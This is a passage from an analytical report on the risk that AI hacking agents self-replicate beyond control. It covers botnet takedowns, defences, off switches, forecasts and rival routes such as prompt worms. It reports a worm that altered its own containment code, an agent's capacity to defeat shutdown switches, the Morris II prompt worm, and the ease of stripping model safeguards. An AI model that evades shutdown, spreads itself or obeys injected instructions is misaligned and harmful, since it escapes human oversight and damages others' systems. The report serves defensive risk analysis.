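The Toronto design avoids even that expense because the worm runs on stolen machines. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's marginal cost per new infection at zero. Each captured GPU machine runs its own copy of the model, so seizing any one of them doesn't stop the worm. But the cost estimate leaves out the work of replacing machines that their owners take back, which the experiment didn't test. The owners also pay for the stolen computing power, which gives them a reason to look for the thief.

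According to The Korea Times, Anthropic warns that a replicator built to its household design would be hard to stop because "there's no centralized point to shut off". The trade publication SC Media adds that slow spread could be hard to detect, although providers could look for unusual traffic and quarantine the affected customers.

But slow spread also gives defenders time, and a population of agents on television boxes would have little computing power for coping with new defences. Moving the model is also conspicuous, because it takes up about 13 gigabytes even when compressed, and television boxes normally download far more than they upload. An internet provider might notice the uploads even if the box's owner didn't.

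Lee is right that defenders can exploit an agent's need to run a model. But a single company can act alone only when the agent uses that company's service. In the other designs, the power to cut the agent off is divided among thousands of owners and internet providers. The attacker also faces a trade-off, because the design that is hardest to cut off has the least computing power. Better small models could ease that trade-off by making the agent more capable on the same machines.

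### What takedowns did to Kimwolf

Kimwolf is an ordinary botnet whose human operators sell access to the devices for attacks that flood websites with traffic. It runs mostly on the kind of television box that Anthropic used, so it gives some idea of what takedowns can achieve.

The network company Lumen had been blocking Kimwolf's command servers for months before the police acted. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) reports that Lumen cut off more than 550 servers belonging to Kimwolf and its parent botnet, Aisuru, in four months. That is more than four a day, so the operators must have kept replacing them. In January 2026 the two botnets still controlled well over two million devices. A researcher told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that by February the operators were testing backup control networks to keep Kimwolf stable during takedowns.

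On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against the Kimwolf, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The botnets had hijacked more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). American investigators seized web domains and virtual servers, while the Canadian and German operations targeted the people who ran the botnets. The stated aim was to prevent further infections and limit or end the botnets' ability to attack. The statement doesn't mention cleaning the infected devices, and many presumably still had the weakness that had let the botnets in.

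A day later, FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) reported that a new rival had appeared. In May, Canadian police arrested a man accused of running Kimwolf. In August, Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42 described a new version of the botnet. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* explains that this version finds its command server through a record on a public blockchain, so there is no company the police can order to remove the record. The new version had been active since February, a month before the seizures. The researchers don't know whether the original operators made it or somebody else took over the name.

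This is good evidence that Kimwolf survived in some form, but not that it regained its former size, since CyberScoop doesn't say how many devices the new version controls. Even so, the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, which is about a separate operation, acknowledges that services selling this kind of attack have continued to multiply.

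An AI agent could be harder or easier to stop this way. If each replica carried its own model and goal, it wouldn't need a command server, so seizing one wouldn't stop it. But if the replicas relied on a shared model server, losing it would disrupt them more than losing command servers disrupted Kimwolf. A replacement model server needs the weights and a powerful GPU, whereas Kimwolf's operators need only a machine that can send short commands.

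### Four layers of defence

The HACCA report groups defences into four layers: delay, defend, detect and disrupt. It presents most of the specific measures as untested starting points and says no single one is likely to be reliable against a sophisticated agent.

Delay means keeping the most capable models away from attackers for longer. It doesn't lower R, but it gives defenders time to prepare. For example, a data centre can limit how much data leaves it each day. If a model takes up one terabyte and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, stealing the weights takes 100 days. Such a limit protects only closed models.

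Another form of delay is to give trusted defenders strong hacking models before anyone else. The July attack on Hugging Face showed why they might need them. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with commercial models, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the work. They had to run the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead. Safeguards that slow an investigation can lengthen *L*, even if they also make attacks harder.

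The defend layer makes computers harder to break into. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that the UK already takes the simple step of banning default passwords on connected devices, though Anthropic's researchers expect AI botnets to adapt to defences. AI can also find and repair flaws. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted and fixed 68%, at an average of 45 minutes and $152 per task. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch flaws in the same way. But owners still have to install the patches, and a hospital can't simply switch off its equipment to do so.

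Good defences can withstand a larger number of attackers. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential increases in the number of attacks, even when attackers are creative enough to make every attempt different. For example, if an attacker has to get past three independent defences that each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Adding a fourth reduces that to one in 10,000, which offsets a tenfold increase in attacks.

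Lohn's result depends on the defences failing independently, but one stolen administrator password may defeat several at once. A worm can also avoid well-defended targets and spread among neglected ones. The result is therefore more reassuring for a well-defended network, such as a bank's, than for the internet as a whole.

Detection is harder if an agent varies its behaviour, because security software often looks for known features. Decoys may help. In one experiment that the HACCA report cites, AI attackers directed about 90% of their commands at decoy machines and files. If a real agent wasted the same share of its effort, *f* would fall to a tenth, and an R of 5 would become 0.5. This estimate is very optimistic, since few networks have so many decoys and better models may learn to recognise them.

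The disrupt layer covers account closures, seizures and network blocks. It also includes the more speculative idea of leaving misleading text where an agent will read it. Defenders seldom get enough contact with an unknown agent to learn what reliably misleads it, but if they can identify the open-weight model it runs on, they can download a copy and experiment on that. Text that misleads one replica might mislead many, because they would all share the weakness.

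### Safeguards a builder could include

An agent's builder can add safeguards that outside defenders can't. Stuxnet had an expiry date. An agent could also have a remote off switch, a limit on its number of copies, or a regular check that shuts it down when the operator stops answering. The HACCA report suggests a separate monitoring agent that travels with the main one and destroys it if it behaves abnormally.

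A shutdown command can work even on a network with no central server. Mozi was a botnet of home routers and video recorders that passed instructions to one another. In 2023 its activity collapsed after somebody sent a shutdown command signed with the makers' secret key. The security firm ESET suspected either the makers or the Chinese authorities, with the makers' cooperation. Anthropic's household design could be shut down in a similar way only if its builder had included such a command and somebody still had the key.

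An agent's off switch might fail, most directly because the agent could remove it. The Toronto worm several times changed code that was meant to contain it, and an agent built to avoid shutdown may try to get around its own off switch as it would any other obstacle. A written instruction to stop is especially weak protection. A monitoring agent with its own model and memory would be harder to tamper with, but it needs extra computing power, and the main agent might leave it out when installing its next copy.

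A military builder will want to hide the shutdown switch well, because an enemy who discovers it can end the operation or perhaps take control. The shutdown command then has to reach agents that have no regular contact with their operator, without revealing who sent it. An automatic check needs no message but can shut agents down by mistake. The HACCA report recommends accepting more mistaken shutdowns because losing control would be worse than losing the operation, but a commander who badly wants the operation to succeed may disagree.

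Even a shutdown command that rarely fails can leave survivors when there are many replicas. Suppose 10,000 replicas are due to shut down, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing to receive or act on the command. On average, about ten will survive, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 22,000. If they survived because they lacked a shutdown switch, their copies will lack it too, and the next shutdown command would have no effect on the new population.

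A safeguard such as a built-in expiry date works only in versions of the agent that contain it. Someone who steals or downloads the agent can delete the expiry date before releasing it again.

### Global measures

If all of this failed, governments might consider more drastic measures. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of RAND assessed three: detonating nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics, shutting down the internet worldwide, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools might not be effective, which makes prevention more important.

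An internet shutdown would reduce *f* to almost nothing while it lasted. It would require companies and governments in many countries to cooperate, and the largest network operators to stop telling other networks how to reach their customers. The shutdown would have little effect on *L*, because a replica with its own model could stay on its machine and start spreading again when the connection returned. It would also stop patches from reaching vulnerable computers, as happened on a smaller scale when sites turned off their email during the Morris worm outbreak.

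A program that hunts the agent would have to enter other people's computers, much as a worm does. Somebody tried this in 2003 with Welchia, which removed the Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's patch, but Welchia produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks. The US Justice Department has taken a more careful approach on a small scale, using a search warrant to remove malicious software from hundreds of victims' systems in the United States. Doing the same for an agent in dozens of countries would require each government's cooperation, and the agent could keep spreading while they negotiated.

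An electromagnetic pulse would disable the computers running the agent, but it would also disable the hospitals, power stations and communications that people were trying to protect. It is hard to imagine an agent with the computing power of 40 H100s that would justify that damage.

### Eradication and suppression

Eradication means that no working copy is left anywhere, while suppression means keeping the number of copies low enough that they do limited harm. Both require R to stay at or below 1 for a long time.

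Eradication is slow if defenders bring R only just below 1. Suppose there are 100,000 replicas and each lasts ten days. If R is 0.5, the expected number falls below one after about 17 generations, or less than six months. If R is 0.9, it takes about 109 generations, or three years, and defenders have to keep R that low throughout. Even after that, the agent could return from old backups or disconnected machines.

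A single large clean-up would set the agent back only by weeks if the flaws stayed open. Wiping 99% of those 100,000 replicas would leave 1,000, which would grow back to 100,000 in about 20 days at three days per doubling, or about six weeks at 150 hours per doubling. Defenders would gain more if they used that time to patch machines, so that the surviving replicas had fewer machines to spread to.

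Eradication is most plausible if all of the agent's copies depend on one account or server, or if the agent can run only on a few GPU machines with attentive owners. It's much less plausible if the copies are spread across millions of neglected household devices. Even after eradication, anyone who had saved a copy could release the agent again.

The HACCA report says rogue agents could become the "roaches of the internet", overrunning unprotected machines but staying at a stable number under constant pressure. Anthropic's researchers likewise recommend making it hard for replicators to spread while preparing for "a world where they are here to stay", Cybernews reports. The agent would then no longer meet the definition of uncontrolled spread, because defenders would have stopped its growth. But they would have to keep up the effort, and internet providers and device owners might lose interest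 once the agent was no longer in the news, much as owners left Conficker on unpatched machines for years.

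## How likely is it, how soon, and is it the likeliest narrow route?

Forecasters have given dates from the end of 2026 to 2030 for some version of this danger, but nobody seems to have published a probability that a hacking agent will spread beyond control. The dates differ mostly because the forecasts are about different events, and less because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving.

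### Four forecasts of different things

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei imagined a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his worry that "in 6–12 months", or between March and September 2027, such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, gives only the early end of that range, half a year. Amodei was describing what a swarm might be able to do, and he gave no probability that it would happen.

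Anthropic's red team, the staff who look for dangerous uses of AI models, published its forecast a month later. It expects models with 30 billion weights or fewer to match GLM-5.2's result in its replication test by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. The Korea Times describes the red team's post as apparently the first attempt to explain how Amodei's botnet might come about. But the red team studied a small model on cheap devices, while Amodei has in mind a swarm of advanced agents working together. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes the team as conceding that such a replicator may be slow, "with a doubling time of days". CBS News' *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices* adds that the researchers don't know what form replication would take. It might be a "digital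 slime mold" spread over many devices or, closer to Amodei's warning, stronger models that break into data centres.

Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, a company that tests AI models for developers and governments. He told Engadget he would have named the summer of 2027 as the time to be "really worried" about self-replicating models. He was not predicting an outbreak that summer. He added that Anthropic may know things about current research that he doesn't.

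The HACCA report's estimate of 2028 to 2030 is for a much more capable agent, one that can run a months-long attack at the level of an organised criminal group. Even then, the report describes loss of control as unlikely with early versions.

| Forecast | What it predicts | When | Basis | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A swarm of advanced agents could take over the internet | March to September 2027 | The Hugging Face attack and the pace of AI progress | A more capable swarm is similarly misaligned |
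| Anthropic's red team | Small models match GLM-5.2 in a simplified test | End of 2026 | Past improvement in small models | Improvement continues at the same rate |
| Canal | He would be "really worried" | Summer 2027 | His own judgement | None stated |
| HACCA report | An agent can run a months-long attack by itself | 2028 to 2030 | Growth in the length of tasks that agents complete | Doubling times stay at seven to eight months |

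All four could therefore be right. A small model might pass the red team's test in December 2026, years before any agent could run a long attack on a well-defended network. Only the red team and Canal forecast something close to a narrow route. Amodei's swarm would presumably run on general models at least as capable as those in the July attack, so even if his forecast came true, it would not show that a system good at little besides hacking can escape control.

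### What has happened since

The red team's forecast is the only one due soon enough to check. As of mid-November 2026, six weeks before the deadline, no small model was publicly known to have passed the test.

Two trends cited in the HACCA report offer a rough check on the date. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about three months, and a model that fits on one gaming GPU can match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. GLM-5.2 was available by July 2026, when Hugging Face's staff used it to investigate the break-in. If it was three months behind, the best closed models had reached its level by about April, and a model small enough for a gaming GPU should reach that level between October 2026 and April 2027. The red team's date falls in the first half of that period and Canal's shortly after it. But these lags come from general measures of ability, and small models have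 been worse at combining the steps of replication than at carrying out each step.

Real attackers have also automated more of their work. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) attributes the automated attack system Google found on an exposed server to Russian-speaking hackers. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that some of the system's models ran locally, out of reach of any AI company. The server also held scripts for exploring a network after a break-in and keeping access to it. Those are some of the tools a worm would need, but neither article describes the system copying itself.

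In November, outages at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase revived interest in Amodei's warning. The US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated an unnamed contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, though he said he was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports other explanations for three of them: a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. The outages are therefore not evidence for Amodei's forecast, though they suggest that the early effects of a real AI worm could be hard to tell from ordinary failures.

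### Reworking the HACCA estimate

The HACCA report bases its dates on the length of task that an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR found that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, could do software tasks of 6 hours and 34 minutes. UK AISI found that models could do hacking tasks of 1 hour and 20 minutes, probably in mid-2025. The report's target is one month of work, or about 192 hours. Reaching that target from METR's figure takes 4.9 doublings, which gives late 2028 at seven months per doubling. Reaching it from UK AISI's figure takes 7.2 doublings, which gives spring 2030 at eight months per doubling.

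Both starting points are now out of date. In spring 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most METR's tasks can reliably measure. UK AISI has since cut its estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks from eight months to under five. If each doubling takes five months, the 7.2 doublings would take three years, which moves the later date from spring 2030 to mid-2028.

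However, one month of work is a low target for an agent that has to keep an attack going for several months. A target of 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work for one person, seems more suitable. Going from 16 hours to 1,000 takes about six doublings, since 16 × 2⁶ = 1,024. That would take four years if each doubling took eight months, or two years if each took four months.

| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | Date at eight months each | Date at four months each |
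|---|---|---|---|
| 192 hours, 50% success | 3.6 | Summer 2028 | Spring 2027 |
| 1,000 hours, 50% success | 6 | Spring 2030 | Spring 2028 |
| 1,000 hours, 80% success | 8.8 | Early 2032 | Early 2029 |

The middle row gives the same range as the HACCA report, 2028 to 2030, for a target about five times as long. The last row adjusts for reliability, because agents that must succeed more often can complete only much shorter tasks. GPT-5.2's limit fell from 6 hours and 34 minutes to 55 minutes when METR required 80% success instead of 50%. The row assumes the same ratio, about seven, for later models.

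### A long attack in a test network

UK AISI also tests models on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. One exercise is a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring it to taking it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. On average, the model completed 22 of the 32 steps.

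This fits fairly well with METR's 16-hour estimate, since a model that completes half of 16-hour tasks should complete a smaller share of 20-hour ones. It is also better evidence about hacking than a software test, because each step builds on access gained in earlier ones.

It also shows how much more reliable agents would need to be to carry out longer attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent that finished 30% of the time would get past each step about 96% of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.3). At that rate, it would complete an attack with ten times as many steps about once in 170,000 attempts. To finish the longer attack 30% of the time, it would need to get past each step about 99.6% of the time. These figures are rough because the steps surely differ in difficulty.

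The range had no active defenders and agents weren't penalized for setting off alarms, whereas a HACCA has to succeed against people trying to stop it. The exercise also didn't require the agent to copy itself, so even a perfect score would be only indirect evidence about spread.

### Why task length may mislead

Measuring progress by task length could make a HACCA seem closer than it is, because the tests leave out some of what it would need, including keeping its activity secret for months and changing plans when defenders respond. If it needs all of its abilities at once, it won't be possible until the slowest one has developed. METR has found that the tasks agents can handle are 40 to 100 times shorter when they have to operate ordinary software through its screens and menus than when they write code. Closing that gap would take five to seven doublings, or about three and a half to four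 and a half years at eight months each. A hacking agent can do most of its work by typing commands, but it may need to use screens and menus to open accounts or run a victim's programs.

The measure can also make the danger seem further away than it is. Many parts of a real attack are already short enough for current agents. On average, intruders take about 48 minutes to get from the first computer to a second, and about 11 hours to first target the system that manages a company's user accounts. Several copies of an agent could also divide up an operation that would take ten people three months, and work on different parts at once.

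Task length matters even less for a worm, because many short tasks in a row can keep its population going. The HACCA dates are therefore a poor guide to when an AI worm could first spread, though they are more relevant to when a population of agents could survive a determined effort to remove it.

### From the best models to everyone's

If the first model capable of supporting a HACCA is closed, its developer can restrict who uses it and watch for attacks. But a three-month lag would leave little time before an open-weight model could do the same work. At one doubling every four months, the open model would be less than one doubling behind. Built-in refusals wouldn't offer much protection once the open model was available. Canal told Engadget that his company, working with the research group FAR.AI, found that more or less any published method of removing a model's safeguards works.

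People who can download the model may still lack the hardware to run it. The HACCA report predicts that the first such system will need tens to hundreds of H100s, more than many criminal groups could obtain. It also cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three each year. A system that needs 100 H100s at first would then need between 11 and 25 two years later. A botnet as big as Kimwolf, with at most the power of 40 H100s, could in principle supply that, but splitting a large model across thousands of slow home connections would waste much of the botnet's computing power.

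### The argument over Amodei's warning

Security specialists soon objected to Amodei's forecast. Numa Dhamani, who heads machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, even for AI agents. The internet consists of many separate networks that use different technologies, so there is no single thing to capture. She thinks asking what "take over" means in practice would be more useful. Greg Notch, chief technology officer at the security company Expel, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how the concept would become reality.

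Notch's complaint seems fair. The OpenAI agents ran on the company's own computers, so OpenAI could end their runs. A persistent botnet would need its models to run where nobody could easily shut them down. To do that, the agents would have to steal their own weights, switch to an open-weight model or keep using their developer's computers without anyone noticing. In Sabin's account of the warning, Amodei doesn't explain which of these he expects.

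Others replied that a swarm could do great damage without taking over the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising just a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, argued that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could be very disruptive even if they made mistakes.

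In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of those in use. It grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, and one estimate put the losses of large American companies alone at more than $5 billion. This was an accident. An agent that reached customers through a similar update could do much more harm, because it could choose what to damage.

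But the reply defends a claim about damage, not uncontrolled spread. A swarm could cripple thousands of companies in an afternoon and be gone by the following week. Madduluri and Nelson support the part of Amodei's warning about damage, while Dhamani and Notch mostly attack the part about taking over the internet. None of them settles whether a much smaller population of agents could persist.

The people making these forecasts also have interests in them. Amodei used his warning to argue for slowing AI development, and Anthropic filed to go public soon after the red team's post. Some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating how dangerous their products are to advertise them. Canal thinks the companies are more likely worried that their rivals are reckless. The specialists on both sides work for security or software companies, which may gain from appearing either alert or level-headed.

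### What a probability would have to include

The four forecasts are mainly about when certain abilities will arrive. Uncontrolled spread also requires that somebody releases an agent or lets one escape, that R stays above 1 outside the laboratory, and that nobody can then stop the spread. Estimating the overall probability would mean multiplying the probabilities of all these conditions.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 90% chance that a capable agent exists by some date, an 80% chance that one gets out if it exists, a 50% chance that its R is then above 1, and a 10% chance that defenders fail to stop it. Multiplied together, these give a 3.6% chance of uncontrolled spread. Raising the chance that defenders fail to 50% increases the result to 18%, while making the agent certain to exist by that date increases it only from 3.6% to 4%. On figures like these, the success of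 defenders matters far more than how soon the ability arrives, which has been the subject of much of the public argument. There is almost no evidence about how likely defenders are to succeed.

### Other narrow routes

Judging whether hacking agents are the *likeliest* narrow route also requires comparing them with other specialised systems. The relevant factors for each system are whether the AI itself spreads, whether it gets its own means of running and whether the ability exists now.

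| Route | Does the AI itself spread? | Does it get its own means of running? | Does the ability exist now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking agents | Yes | Yes, by taking over computers | Nearly every step, in laboratories |
| Prompts that spread between AI assistants | Only the instructions | It doesn't need to, since each assistant already has a model | Yes, in laboratories |
| Scams that buy computing power | Yes, onto rented servers | Yes, with money | Only some of the steps |
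| Biological design tools | No, but an organism might | No | Yes, for simple viruses, with people doing the laboratory work |
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | The weapons exist, but they don't reproduce |
| Persuasion | Only if people copy it | Only through people | Weakly, in a few cases |

#### Prompts that spread between assistants

A prompt worm is text that gets an AI assistant to pass it on. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated one, called Morris II, on assistants that read and answer email. An assistant that processed an email containing hidden instructions followed them and copied them into its own messages. The assistants that received those messages did the same.

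This is the strongest rival to the hacking agent. It doesn't need to carry a model or find a GPU, because every assistant it reaches already has a model that somebody else pays for. It also needs little skill of its own. The number of possible hosts grows as more people let AI assistants read and send their messages. If an infected assistant sent 200 emails before someone noticed, and 1% of them reached another assistant that obeyed the instructions, R would be 2.

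The same example shows why a prompt worm may be easier to stop. If an AI company adds a filter that cuts the 1% to 0.4%, R falls to 0.8 and the worm dies out. Many assistants depend on a few companies' models, so one change can protect millions of them. Assistants that run open-weight models on their owners' computers would not get that protection, and as more people use such assistants, prompt worms will become harder to contain.

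Whether a prompt worm counts as AI spreading depends partly on the definition, because its instructions spread while the models stay where they are. The worm may also have no continuing plan beyond copying a paragraph. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes an agent made of a few text files that calls a commercial model. Such an agent falls between a prompt worm and a full copy. If it later switched to an open-weight model on a hijacked machine, it would become an ordinary AI worm. A prompt worm could well be the first AI-related program to spread widely without its maker's control, but it seems less likely than a hacking agent to remain beyond everyone's control.

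#### Scams that buy computing power

An agent that made money from fraud could rent servers and install copies of itself on them. It would have one clear advantage over a hacking agent, because the servers' owners would not be trying to take them back. UK AISI found in 2025 that models were good at tasks involved in obtaining computing power, such as navigating a cloud provider's website. They were much worse at keeping access to the computers and setting up copies on them.

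Such an agent's growth depends on its profits. If it earns $30 a day after paying for its server, and a copy costs $300 to set up, it can fund a new copy every ten days. R is above 1 only if the agent lasts more than ten days before a bank or cloud provider closes its accounts. Fraud victims complain and payments leave records, so investigators have more ways to find this agent than one that just uses a neglected machine.

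Fraud also takes broader ability than breaking into weak computers, and a hacking agent can avoid much of the work by stealing what it needs. Criminals would probably combine the two methods, and it might be impossible to tell which method caused the spread.

#### Biology, weapons and persuasion

Biological design tools are AI models that propose proteins or whole genomes. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using such models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. A dangerous virus made this way could spread uncontrollably, but the model that designed it would stay on its computer, and people or machines would have to make the virus. Such an outbreak would be the result of misuse or a laboratory accident, and would not meet this report's definition of uncontrolled AI spread.

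An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Its operators could lose control of it for a while, with deadly results, but a drone can't build another drone. It needs ammunition and either fuel or a charged battery, and replacing it takes a factory. If its software escaped and began copying itself between computers, it would be spreading by hacking.

A persuasive AI would have to get people to copy it or keep it running. There is weak evidence that this can happen. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users who had grown attached to it complained, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. But OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests, and users couldn't keep it running themselves because they didn't have the weights. With an open-weight model, a single devoted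 user could keep a copy running, but that copy would still be under someone's control if its owner could switch it off at any time.

### Likeliest and most harmful

Hacking and fraud are the only routes here in which the AI itself spreads and obtains what it needs to run. Hacking is further along, because agents have already broken into test machines and set up working copies there, while the equivalent chain of steps for fraud is incomplete. That is a good reason to rank hacking agents first under this definition. The ranking would be less certain if the definition also covered instructions that spread without a model, since prompt worms need fewer abilities and cheaper hosts.

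The most likely route to uncontrolled spread may not be the most harmful. An AI worm that mined cryptocurrency on old television boxes might persist for years and do little damage, while an engineered virus could kill millions of people without any AI copying itself. If one route were a tenth as likely as another but a thousand times as harmful, its expected harm would be a hundred times greater.

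In a June 2026 essay, Amodei instead ordered the risks by when they might arrive. He treated cyber risks as already present, thought biological risks might soon follow, and expected that serious risks from AI acting autonomously might not be far behind. This ordering doesn't show how likely or how large each risk is. It also separates cyber risk from autonomy risk, although a spreading hacking agent would involve both.

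No published forecast appears to give probabilities for these routes using the same definition of spread and the same time period. A useful forecast would have to specify how many replicas count as spread, how long they must survive and whether copied prompts count. For now, the case that hacking agents are the likeliest narrow route rests on what each kind of system can do and what it needs to run.
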